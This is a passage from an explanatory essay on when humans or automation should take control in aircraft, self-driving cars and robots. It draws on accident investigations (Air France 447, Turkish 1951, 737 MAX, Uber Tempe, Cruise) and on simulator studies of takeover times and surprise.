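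The sleeping colleague would be an extreme case of Bainbridge's operator, with no recent knowledge of the flight and slow to respond. EASA did not rule out the idea for future cockpits. But its conclusion supports the fallback view in one respect, that an airline should not leave one pilot at the controls while the other sleeps until the aircraft can cope alone for as long as the sleeping pilot takes to wake and understand the situation.

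### The Cruise accident

A fallback can also cause harm. On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked hard but struck her and stopped with her partly underneath. It then pulled over towards the kerb to reach what its designers regarded as a safer position, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She was seriously injured.

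Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise's lawyers hired, traced the decision to the software's classification of the crash as a side impact. The taxi was programmed to get out of traffic after a side impact, but to stay where it was after a frontal one. A camera on the left side showed the woman's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them, but it did not identify or track her as a person. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed their software to keep them stationary after similar crashes.

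As on Qantas flight 72, the automation took a protective action that would have been appropriate if its information had been correct. The accident also shows that humans contribute general caution as well as quick reactions. Almost any driver who had just hit a pedestrian would have got out and looked before moving the car. The software lacked that caution and had only a list of crash types with a response for each. Bainbridge warned that designers' errors are a major source of operating problems, and a fallback is one more thing they must get right in advance.

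Yet the case does not support relying on a late takeover, because the car began to move again within moments, too soon for a remote operator to understand what had happened and intervene. A better fallback would have kept the car still until a person had checked around and beneath it. People are far more useful in that role because they have time to look.

Stopping can also be dangerous. San Francisco's fire department complained that year about stationary robotaxis blocking its engines, and a car stopped in a motorway lane can cause a crash. Regulators have not settled how to judge where a car stops. *ADS* (2026), a proposal from the engineering society SAE, noted that the new UN rules do not require a report when a car reaches its fallback state in an unsafe location, or when it comes into conflict with other traffic on the way. In July 2026 the UN group postponed the question of stopping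 places that contribute to a later collision until its next phase, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Systems with nowhere safe to stop

Many systems have no state that is safe in every situation. An aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches a runway, a nuclear reactor needs cooling long after it shuts down, and a car that stops in a smoke-filled tunnel may trap its passengers. The objection is that such systems cannot meet a rule requiring a safe state.

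Proponents can reply that the fallback only has to be safer than the alternatives. Regulation 157 accordingly uses the term "minimum risk". The fallback can also be a manoeuvre that takes time, as with Autoland. Autoland made a safe outcome possible in the kind of system Bainbridge had used as her counterexample. A startled human is also no quicker or better informed when there is no safe state.

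This reply is weaker when the equipment needed for the fallback is itself faulty. Autoland works only if the aircraft still responds to its commands and satellite navigation provides a position. Regulation 157 has the same problem. After a severe failure, the car may no longer be able to meet the requirements. It must then aim for a safe transfer back to the driver, so in the rarest and worst cases safety again depends on a last-second takeover.

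Engineers can reduce dependence on a last-second takeover by adding a second set of brakes, steering motors and computers that does not share the first set's faults. They can also limit the conditions in which the system operates. Regulation 157 originally limited automated driving to 60 km/h, and it now allows higher speeds only for cars that can change lanes during the minimum risk manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder. If neither measure can make a system safe enough, the remaining option for proponents is Bainbridge's advice not to build it. That advice is easier to follow for a new product than for the airliners and reactors that people already depend on.

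## Do pilots take over in time?

Airliners in service rely on pilots to take over when the automation fails. To show that an aircraft is safe despite such failures, its maker has to assume how quickly the pilots will take over.

### What certification assumes

In an autopilot failure test, the crew introduces a fault and measures what it does to the aircraft before a pilot recovers. The FAA counts from the moment at which a pilot with no view outside should recognise the need to act. For a fault that drives a control hard to one side, makers must normally allow at least one second for recognition, and movement of the control column or wheel alone does not count as a cue. The test pilot then has to wait out the reaction times given earlier, three seconds in cruise and one on approach:

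cruise: 1 + 3 = 4 seconds before recovery starts

approach: 1 + 1 = 2 seconds before recovery starts

The wait is necessary because the test pilot knows that a fault is coming. But international reviewers of the Boeing 737 MAX's certification found no studies to support the FAA's times, and concluded from past accidents that pilots may take much longer. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, quotes their review.

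The assumed response times affect how much protection a designer has to build. Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic trim function, as a "major" hazard, meaning one that might reduce control or add to the crew's workload. That classification relied on the pilots responding in time, and it did not require a second sensor.

Boeing checked the classification in a simulator by moving the stabiliser at the speed and for the duration of an MCAS command. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and noticed the nose drop. But the NTSB found that these tests left out the other effects of a false angle-of-attack reading. On both accident flights, the false reading also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The accident crews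 therefore had to pick out the stabiliser problem from several others, which the simulator pilots did not have to do.

On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, MCAS first moved the stabiliser for nine seconds. The captain began to trim against it about three seconds after that movement ended, or roughly 12 seconds after it began. At MCAS's speed, the stabiliser moves about 1.1 degrees if the pilot reacts in four seconds, and the full 2.5 degrees if the pilot takes ten.

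Boeing had evidence of slow reactions long before the crashes. In a simulator assessment that an engineer described in November 2012, one test pilot, helped by good teamwork, dealt with a runaway stabiliser in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic", the FAA's term for failures expected to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. The engineer asked colleagues whether to classify the hazard as catastrophic, assuming that some pilots would be too slow. Boeing repeated the ten-second finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that anyone had told the FAA.

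Two test pilots are too few to show how reaction times vary among airline crews, and the assessment predated the 2016 redesign that raised the limit on an MCAS movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Still, a safety case could not treat four seconds as an upper limit, because one professional pilot took longer than that to react.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls. At 35,000 ft, ice crystals apparently blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to alternate law, which has no hard limit to prevent a stall. The times below come from the BEA's final report (2012).

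| Seconds after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The copilot in the right seat says he has the controls and pulls the nose up. The stall warning sounds twice, briefly |
| 11 | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 | The left airspeed display recovers and reads 223 knots, about 50 less than before |
| 44 | The nose is down to about 6 degrees, and the angle of attack is just under 5 |
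| 46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The flying pilot selects full thrust and pulls back |
| About 61 | All three airspeed displays agree again, at 185 knots |
| 92 | The other copilot takes control, and the flying pilot takes it back almost at once without saying so |
| 97 | The captain returns. Within seconds the stall warning stops, with the angle of attack above 40 degrees |
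| About 132 | The flying pilot pushes forward, the speeds become valid and the stall warning sounds again |
| 263 | The recording ends |

When the autopilot disconnected on Air France Flight 447, the copilot took the controls at once and announced it. A test of reaction time would have rated this takeover as excellent, but his prompt inputs caused a stall that the crew never diagnosed, and everyone aboard died. *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, by the aviation news site AVweb, notes that the aircraft left its flight envelope less than a minute after the disconnection, before the captain was back. The fall lasted more than three minutes, but the crew could have used that time only if they had known to lower the nose and keep it down.

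The warnings made the diagnosis harder. The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, then stopped when the airspeed readings became invalid, even though the stall was much deeper by then. When the pilot finally pushed the stick forward, the readings and the warning returned, so the correct action appeared to make things worse. According to the NTSB, the BEA also concluded that the sequence of failure messages did not help the crew identify the blocked probes or connect them with a procedure.

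All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator, the flying copilot only four months earlier. Yet neither copilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. AVweb reports that neither had trained in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude, so the simulator practice had prepared them for only part of what they faced.

### Turkish Airlines 1951

The crew of a Boeing 737-800 approaching Amsterdam on 25 February 2009 instead had a problem because their automation stayed on. The first officer was flying while the captain instructed him and a third pilot observed. The left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, wrongly read -8 ft.

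The autothrottle, which sets engine thrust automatically, used that reading. As the crew started down towards the runway, it switched to a mode meant for the last 27 ft of a landing and closed the throttles. The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which worked, and kept the aircraft on its approach path by raising the nose as the speed fell. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) describes this sequence.

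| Seconds from the stick shaker | Event |
|---|---|
| At least 84 before | The throttles close, and the word "RETARD" appears on both pilots' displays |
| 24 before | The speed drops below the selected 144 knots, at about 750 ft |
| 0 | The stick shaker starts at about 460 ft. The first officer pushes the thrust levers just over halfway, and the autothrottle pulls them back. The captain takes control |
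| 3 | One of the pilots switches the autothrottle off, with the levers at idle |
| 4 | The autopilot goes off at 420 ft, and a pilot pushes the column forward |
| 9 | A pilot pushes the levers fully forward |
| 13 | The engines reach full thrust |
| 16 | The aircraft hits a field 1.5 km from the runway |

Nine of the 135 people aboard Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 died when it crashed in 2009, including all three pilots. The first officer had responded correctly to the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, almost at once. The Dutch Safety Board concluded that a full and immediate recovery would have kept the aircraft flying.

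The autothrottle undid the first officer's correction, but this accounts for only the first three of the nine seconds lost. For the next six seconds, the autothrottle was off and the levers stayed at idle. The investigators presume that the captain's takeover interrupted the first officer's push. The captain may not have realised that the levers had moved back. If so, the correction, which the automation had already weakened, was lost when control passed from the first officer to the captain.

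A 2006 rule covers overriding automatic thrust. In the FAA's test, a pilot overrides the autothrottle with one hand while flying with the other. The 737-800 entered service in 1998, eight years before the rule.

Most of the time available for taking over had passed before the stick shaker started. For well over a minute, the crew had only visual signs of trouble: the word on the displays, the falling speed, the rising nose and, below 126 knots, a flashing frame around the airspeed. They were busy with the landing checklist. The airline's rules required them to finish it by 1,000 ft or abandon the approach.

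The pilots knew the altimeter had failed. The observing pilot mentioned it more than a minute before the stick shaker, and the captain agreed. But they could not learn from their manuals that the left altimeter controlled the autothrottle even when the right autopilot was flying. In 2004 Boeing had warned against using the associated autopilot or autothrottle for an approach with a failed radio altimeter. It put this warning in a guide for use before departure, but not in the handbook that crews use in flight. The pilots could therefore notice the fault without seeing a reason to take over.

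### The same emergency with and without surprise

Researchers can isolate the effect of surprise in a simulator by giving the same pilots the same emergency with and without advance notice. This effect is hard to isolate from accident reports because fatigue, poor training or a confusing display may also have contributed.

In 2013, NASA psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested eighteen active Boeing 747 pilots in a high-fidelity simulator. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press summary, all eighteen performed impeccably when the emergencies matched their training, but they took longer to respond when an emergency came unexpectedly. The pilots had the skills, so the delay came from recognising when to use them.

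Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, point out that Casner's team did not report checking whether the pilots had been surprised. Their own experiment included that check. Twenty airline pilots, averaging about 7,000 flying hours, first practised recovering from eight upsets, four of them stalls. They repeated the last one until they could do it properly, which usually took two or three attempts.

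Each pilot then flew two versions of another stall, in an order that varied between pilots. In both, a sudden tailwind took 75 knots off the airspeed in five seconds while the simulator trimmed the nose up without the pilots' knowledge. In one version, the pilots knew a stall would come as they passed a landmark. In the other, they believed the stall exercises were over and that they were about to test an illusion of pitch. Just as the stall began, they were told to rate their motion sickness, which drew their eyes to a scale beside the throttles.

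Landman and colleagues scored four parts of the recovery:

- switching off the autothrottle at least two seconds before any large control input
- pushing the nose down before making strong roll or rudder inputs
- pushing far enough to silence the stick shaker without setting it off again
- trimming the nose down

Pilots had significantly more difficulty following the procedure when the stall surprised them. Questionnaires and physiological measurements confirmed that the trick had increased surprise and, to a lesser extent, startle. Startle is the body's reaction to something sudden or threatening. Surprise is a mismatch between what people expect and what they perceive, which they have to resolve before they can choose the right action.

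This is strong evidence that surprise harms performance, because the pilots had practised stall recovery shortly beforehand and were compared with themselves. It is weaker evidence about exact delays, since looking away from the instruments would slow anyone down, surprised or not. Each pilot also flew alone, whereas an airline crew has a second person who might notice the problem or add to the confusion.

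The FAA ran a larger test in Oklahoma City in late 2013 with 45 Boeing 737 pilots, Halldale's *Prepare to be surprised* reports. All had trained at their airlines to recover from the approach to a stall. The test was mainly meant to compare ways of simulating a stall, as *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training* describes, but each airline pilot also faced a stall without warning. Landman and colleagues cite the test as showing that surprised pilots struggle to apply procedures they have learned. They also note that it didn't compare this with an expected stall, so some of the difficulty may have come from poor stall skills.

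### Warning, handover and training

The FAA asks designers to consider a "bark before bite" alert, which warns pilots that the autopilot may disconnect so that they can prepare for it and are not surprised. The FAA suggests this alert for when the autopilot has to hold a sustained roll or pitch command, or when the aircraft exceeds the autopilot's normal bank or pitch limits.

The FAA bases this advice on past incidents and does not cite a trial showing how much the alert helps. The advice is convincing for ice or uneven fuel, which build up slowly, but less useful when a sensor fails suddenly. On Air France 447, the autopilot could have warned the pilots before disconnecting only if it had also had a short fallback mode that kept flying for several seconds without reliable airspeed, perhaps by holding a fixed pitch and thrust.

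Eric Geiselman and three colleagues, whose experience covers flying, crew training and human factors research, studied two 2009 crashes, Air France 447 and one near Buffalo. *Redesign for sudden autopilot disconnection needed, say flight safety experts* (2013) reports that they compare a sudden disconnection to a pilot abruptly letting go of the controls and telling the other to fly. They want the autopilot to always warn pilots before it disconnects, then hand over control as one pilot does to another, with the receiving pilot acknowledging the transfer.

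Acknowledgement would help when nobody realises that the autopilot has disconnected. It would have made little difference on Air France 447, where the copilot announced within seconds that he had control. On the Turkish flight, too, the captain said he was taking over, but the thrust levers stayed at idle. A useful handover would have to cover the state of the aircraft as well as who is flying it, for example that the airspeeds are unreliable or the engines are at idle. There may not be time to say all this at 460 ft.

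Better alerts could supply some of that information. In 2019, the NTSB recommended that the FAA set standards for systems that show crews which of several alarms matters most, and then require those systems on airliners. It also wanted manufacturers that assume pilots will respond immediately to a fault to consider every alert that fault can trigger. Doing so would have exposed the gap in Boeing's tests. For failures like the one at Amsterdam, the FAA already asks in its guidance for both a sound and a visual signal when an autopilot's or autothrottle's low-speed protection acts.

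The third remedy is to surprise pilots in training. EASA warns that startle and surprise can make people discard well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind. The results from Casner's pilots suggest that practising the same few emergencies in a familiar order may hide this weakness. Unpredictable and varied simulator training appears to help pilots cope with new situations. In one comparison, pilots trained this way did better than the other group in an unexpected situation and about equally well on control tests.

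Pilots should react to the first stall alarm, but they have to fly past it in training to practise recovering from a full stall. *Negative transfer of training*, a simulator study for the FAA, compared two versions of this training, Dynamic and Freeze, for harmful side effects. Pilots in the Dynamic group seemed better at telling a stall from other events, but they felt more time pressure during a surprise event. The researchers found few other differences, so the form of the training does not seem to matter much.

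Training is also limited, as Bainbridge pointed out, because instructors can only rehearse faults that somebody has imagined. Varied surprises may still teach pilots a general habit of checking pitch, thrust and speed before acting. A pilot with that habit would have had a better chance on either of the 2009 flights, although no experiment can show that the habit would have saved either flight.

### Takeovers that worked

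Accident reports make pilots look worse at taking over than they are, because successful takeovers usually aren't investigated. Landman and colleagues note that automation surprises seem to be quite frequent in airline flying and that most have no consequences.

The Amsterdam investigation allows a rare comparison between a failed takeover and successful ones after much the same fault. The Dutch Safety Board learned of six similar radio altimeter incidents, two of them on the same aircraft in the two days before it crashed. All six crews landed safely after switching off the autothrottle and, in most cases, one or both autopilots. Counting the accident, crews coped in six of the seven known cases.

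That is too few cases to give a reliable success rate, and the conditions differed. In the four incidents on other aircraft, at least, the crew was already on a stable approach path, where closed throttles would have looked wrong. Flight 1951 was descending to its path from above, when low thrust is normal, so its crew had less reason to suspect a problem.

The Dutch Safety Board's *Stick shaker warning on ILS final Eindhoven Airport* describes another incident, in which the nose of a 737-800 on autopilot rose rapidly as the aircraft met its approach path from above. When the stick shaker went off, the crew carried out the stall recovery, abandoned the approach and landed normally. The incident shows that a late takeover close to the ground can succeed when the warning is clear and nothing undoes the pilots' correction.

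Outcomes were worse after false angle-of-attack readings on the 737 MAX, where one of three crews landed safely. Those crews faced several alarms at once and an automatic function that kept repeating its command. But three flights are far too few to compare with seven, and the two faults were not equally dangerous.

To calculate how often pilots take over in time, researchers would need to count every time pilots had to take over, including the uneventful cases. Flight recorders hold some of that information. For example, investigators found the two earlier altimeter incidents on the Turkish aircraft in its flight recorder data, which covered the last 25 hours of flight.

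## Do drivers and other operators take over in time?

Driving researchers stage takeovers, usually in simulators, so unlike accident investigators, they can time successful takeovers as well as failed ones. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a self-driving car, often reading or using a phone, until the car asks them to take over or a hazard appears ahead.

Researchers measure how long the driver takes to brake, steer or press a button, and call this the takeover time. It covers only the first part of a takeover because it ends at the driver's first input, whether or not the driver then controls the car well. Many studies end it when the steering wheel has turned 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved a tenth of its travel.

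### How quickly drivers reach the controls

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of takeover time with 4,556 participants. The average takeover times in the 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. In one of the fastest experiments, drivers braked for an obvious red stop sign after 0.87 seconds. In the slowest, drivers had no reason to hurry because the car gave them a 60-second countdown.

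Average takeover times don't show how much drivers differ. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer average also had a wider spread, with a correlation of 0.82. Anything that slows the typical driver therefore probably delays the slowest drivers even more.

To find out what causes delays, they compared conditions within the same study, where little else differed.

| Comparison | Effect on the average takeover time |
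|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Takeover request instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | 0.29 seconds slower |

Using a handheld phone delays takeover far more than using a screen on the dashboard, apparently because moving the hands back to the wheel takes longer than noticing and understanding the request. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise against handheld tasks in any car whose driver might have to take over urgently. Drivers took over about 1.4 seconds faster when they could hear or feel the request than when they could only see it, although only a few studies compared the two. Age had no consistent effect, even in studies that compared people in their twenties with people around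 70. Older drivers may make up for slower reactions by being more cautious.

Practice matters most for interpreting the other results. One earlier takeover made drivers a second faster, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under more than one condition. Many of the published averages therefore describe drivers who had just practised. A motorist who gets a takeover request for the first time in months is more like a volunteer on the first trial.

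### Why a faster takeover can be worse

Drivers take over sooner when they have less time. The average takeover time was 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. Drivers who are not in a hurry check their mirrors and adjust their seating position first, so those who take a long time could often have taken over sooner.

An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, gives average takeover times for the four most common time budgets. Suppose that each budget ends at a stationary obstacle, and that the car is travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second. A driver who only brakes then needs a deceleration of:

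deceleration = speed ÷ (2 × time left after the first input)

| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds | 1.86 seconds | 7.5 metres per second squared |
| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds | 1.95 seconds | 7.1 metres per second squared |
| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 3.31 seconds | 4.2 metres per second squared |
| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds | 3.96 seconds | 3.5 metres per second squared |

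When drivers have three seconds to take over instead of seven, they respond almost two seconds sooner but have to brake about twice as hard. They also have less time to check whether another car is close behind or the next lane is free. The speed and obstacle in this example are invented, but several experiments have also found that drivers given little time respond quickly and brake or steer dangerously hard. A short takeover time can therefore be a sign of danger, and a carmaker that treats it as a measure of safety may favor the wrong design. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving drivers more time, for instance by using longer-range sensors.

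Drivers typically touch the controls after two to four seconds, but they take longer to drive well again. The evidence on how much longer is less direct. Radlmayr and Bengler reviewed 11 studies and judged that less than 7 seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver to take over successfully. Walch and colleagues reviewed 17 and concluded that 10 seconds seemed adequate, although it depended on the driver and the situation. Both reviews judged how much time drivers need to take over, rather than measuring when their driving returned to normal.

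Ten seconds is also the minimum time that UN Regulation No. 157 normally gives a driver before the car starts to stop itself. The research supports that figure for a typical distracted driver, but not for everyone. Zhang and colleagues decline to propose a generally safe amount of time, because accidents come from rare, very slow responses that averages do not describe.

Liang's (2025) systematic review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, credits the 2019 meta-analysis with finding that longer time budgets lead to slower takeovers and better performance. But the meta-analysis measured only takeover time. It took its point about quality from Radlmayr and Bengler's review and from individual experiments, so that point is less firmly established than the effect on speed.

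### What the averages leave out

The most serious omission from average takeover times is the drivers who never responded. If 18 of 20 volunteers take over after an average of 2.7 seconds and the other two hit the obstacle without reacting, a study that leaves those two out reports an average of 2.7 seconds, even though a tenth of the takeovers failed. Zhang and colleagues note that studies sometimes left out such drivers.

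Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Drivers in a simulator know they cannot get hurt, which may make them slower to respond than on a road. But they are also alert volunteers who expect something to happen. In the few studies that tested this, drivers who could anticipate the request responded about half a second faster. These biases work in opposite directions, and the size of each is unknown. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the direction of an effect may carry over to real roads even if its size in seconds does not. For example, it is reasonable to conclude that holding a phone delays takeovers, but not that the delay on a motorway is 1.33 seconds.

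The meta-analysis could not account for fatigue or alcohol because too few studies recorded the driver's state. In a handful of experiments, closing the eyes beforehand added about 1.2 seconds to takeover time, but the volunteers were awake, so the figure may not hold for drivers who have fallen asleep.

### Out of the loop

A driver with both hands on the wheel may still not know what the surrounding traffic is doing. People who have been watching automation are worse at taking over than people who have been doing the task themselves, which psychologists call the out-of-the-loop problem. They lose skill, as Bainbridge described, but they also get less feedback from the machine and lose situation awareness, which is their understanding of what is going on and what is likely to happen next.

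In a 1995 study by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, made some or all of the decisions in a navigation task and then failed. Participants with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide what to do after the failure. Their loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the loss was most likely caused by the change from active to passive processing, because people take in less when they watch decisions being made than when they make them.

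An experiment is too short for skills to fade, so people probably lose track of a situation long before they get out of practice. The delay also came in deciding what to do, which a reaction-time test can miss. A driver may grab the wheel within two seconds and only then start working out which way to steer.

One remedy is to leave people part of the work. To that end, later research, such as *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), explored levels of automation between fully manual and fully automatic control. Haptic steering wheels are also meant to leave drivers part of the work.

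People can also stop paying attention altogether. Automation complacency means checking an automatic system too rarely, usually because it has worked well so far. Gouraud (2017) studied mind wandering in participants who either steered an aircraft around obstacles on a radar display or monitored an automatic system doing the same thing. Their minds wandered more as time passed, and more when the automation was in control. The design is good because only the participant's role differed between the two conditions. Automation also changed how demanding people found the task, but mind wandering did not correlate with those ratings, so a lighter workload does not seem to explain the extra mind wandering. The experiment does not show how many failures people miss when their attention drifts.

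### The Tempe accident

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system had been controlling the car, a Volvo XC90, for about 19 minutes. An operator in the driver's seat had to watch the road, keep her hands near the wheel and her foot above the brake pedal, and take over in an emergency. The times below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

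| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | The software treats her as a stationary object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
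| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and suppresses braking, without alerting the operator |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The suppression ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer left |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |
| 0.7 after | The operator brakes |

The software never identified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It therefore kept predicting that she would stand still or move along the next lane, although she was walking steadily into the car's path.

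Uber's engineers had added the suppression to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. It began whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking. The software then waited for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the car sounded an alert and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. This arbitration rule made the operator solely responsible for the most urgent emergencies, but the car did not alert her when one began.

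She started to steer about a second after looking up, faster than the average of 2.25 seconds in urgent simulator trials, but the time available to take over had run out while she was looking down. The alert sounded only 0.18 seconds before she turned the wheel, which is too short for a human reaction, so she was probably responding to what she saw on the road.

An operator who was watching the road would have had much more time. The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second when its radar first detected the pedestrian. If an operator had noticed her then and taken the average 2.25 seconds to respond, 3.35 seconds would have been left:

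20 ÷ (2 × 3.35) ≈ 3 metres per second squared

That is moderate braking. The pedestrian becomes visible on the car's video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that people could see much farther than the video suggests. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

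The investigators gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and described such prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. The automation made it possible to look away for that long, even if one regards watching television at work as simple misconduct. A person steering by hand could not look down for long without drifting out of the lane, whereas this car kept driving normally. Uber's test cars had already covered the route about 50,000 times.

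The NTSB also found that Uber had made the operator's job harder. It had removed the second person from each test car, and it rarely reviewed the recordings it had of its operators. It had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. In a British test that recreated the crash with a dummy, a standard XC90 either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

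After the accident, Uber brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. It kept Volvo's emergency braking active, let its own system brake to soften an unavoidable crash, and gradually removed the suppression. Better monitoring would probably have helped in Tempe, but the braking changes would have protected the pedestrian even if nobody in the car had been watching the road.

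### A robot that turned for home

In Tempe the operator did nothing until it was almost too late. Operators can also act immediately and persist long after they should have stopped. In *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012) created this kind of conflict with a real wheeled robot.

Thirteen staff from French defence institutions, all of whom had operated robots before, took part one at a time. Each sat in a closed room and saw the robot's surroundings only on a video screen. The robot drove itself to an area and searched for a metal target. The participant then took over with a joystick to read the words painted on both sides of the target, which required bringing the robot's camera within 1.5 metres.

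At that point the experimenters triggered a low-battery signal, and the robot started to drive back to base. The participant could override this by moving the joystick, but the robot headed back again as soon as they let go. Some autopilots use this same supervisory override. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, point out that the operator and the automation can keep taking control back from each other indefinitely.

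The screen showed the reason for the robot's behaviour in three places. The battery icon turned orange with a "Low battery" message, the control mode flashed twice as it changed, and the mission display switched to "Back to base". The researchers had explained these signs beforehand, told participants to let the robot go home immediately, and had them practise the procedure once. Nine of the 13 still kept fighting the robot for the remaining 50 seconds. All nine said afterwards that its behaviour had surprised them and that they had noticed none of the signs.

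Eye-tracking and heart-rate recordings fit what they said.

| During the conflict | Nine who fought the robot | Four who let it go |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the battery icon | None | All four |
| Share of gaze time on the video | 95% | 82% |
| Average number of screen areas they looked at | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| Heart rate above the resting level | 16.8 beats per minute | 3.2 beats per minute |

Psychologists call this narrowing of attention attentional tunnelling, and the refusal to abandon a goal that no longer makes sense perseveration. The two probably reinforce each other. The harder the participants worked to keep the robot near the target, the less they looked at the displays that showed they should stop. The four who let the robot go had been looking around the screen more than the others before the battery signal. Dehais and colleagues suggest that some people may be more resistant to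 tunnelling, but four people are far too few to establish that.

More alarms may not help an operator who isn't looking at the existing ones. Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011), in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, therefore tried removing the video that held the operator's attention. When the battery signal came, the video disappeared, and one second later an explanation of the robot's behaviour took its place for three seconds. The video then returned with the explanation on top of it for three more seconds. The robot stood still throughout.

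All 11 people who received this treatment noticed the failure, and ten let the robot go home. The other understood the warning but thought the battery would last. Without the treatment, eight of 12 people kept fighting the robot's return. Nine of the 11 treated people looked away from the blank video area within a second, five of them straight to the battery gauge. During the failure, the treated group's heart rate was 1.6 beats per minute above rest, compared with 11.5 in the other group.

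The difference between the groups is large, but the experiment does not show which part of the treatment worked. The picture vanished, an explanation appeared where people were already looking, and the robot stopped, and any of these might have been enough. The researchers did not separately test a simpler design, a message across the middle of the video. The 12 untreated participants may also be mostly the same people as in the other paper, since the average ages and years of education nearly match, so the two sets of results should not count as independent evidence of how often people fight the automation.

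Blanking a screen is also dangerous in some settings. A stationary robot can wait for seven seconds, but a driver at motorway speed needs to see the road. Dehais and colleagues recommend the method only as a last resort, when ordinary alerts have failed and the danger is serious. The system would also have to detect that the operator had stopped taking in other information. Tessier and Dehais describe a first attempt to do this using gaze and heart rate. Its results matched the observers' judgement for two people, one who had tunnelled and one who had not.

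## When human and automation disagree, which is more often right?

Early intervention helps only if the person's correction is better than what the automation was doing. The French operators who fought their robot's return to base acted at once, but they were wrong. So an arbitration rule also depends on how often each side is right when they disagree, and on how much harm each kind of mistake causes.

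### The cost threshold

Suppose that in a conflict exactly one side is right. Let p be the chance that it is the human. H is the cost of wrongly following the human, and M is the cost of wrongly following the machine. The expected costs are:

following the human: (1 − p) × H

following the machine: p × M

The human should prevail when the first is smaller than the second, which works out as:

p > H ÷ (H + M)

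If the two mistakes do equal harm, the threshold is 0.5, and the side that is more often right should prevail. If wrongly following the human does 9 units of harm (H) and wrongly following the machine does 1 (M), the threshold is 0.9. A human who is right in 80% of conflicts should still be overruled, because following the human does 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 units of harm on average, while following the machine does 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The same arithmetic underlies Auto-GCAS, the system that automatically pulls a fighter up, since a needless pull-up does far less harm than a crash.

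The chance p covers conflicts only, and overall accuracy is a poor guide to it. Take a machine that is right in 99% of situations and an operator who is right in 95%, with unrelated errors. In 10,000 situations, the operator is right and the machine wrong 95 times, and the reverse happens 495 times:

p = 95 ÷ (95 + 495) ≈ 0.16

Suppose the same machine has an operator who objects only when a second instrument contradicts it. This operator objects in 80 of the 100 situations where the machine is wrong and in 20 of the other 9,900. The machine is still right 99% of the time, but the operator is right in 80 of the 100 disagreements, so p is 0.8. The result depends on whether the person has information that the machine lacks, as the captain of Qantas flight 72 did when false sensor data caused his aircraft to pitch down.

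### Coordinated orders from TCAS

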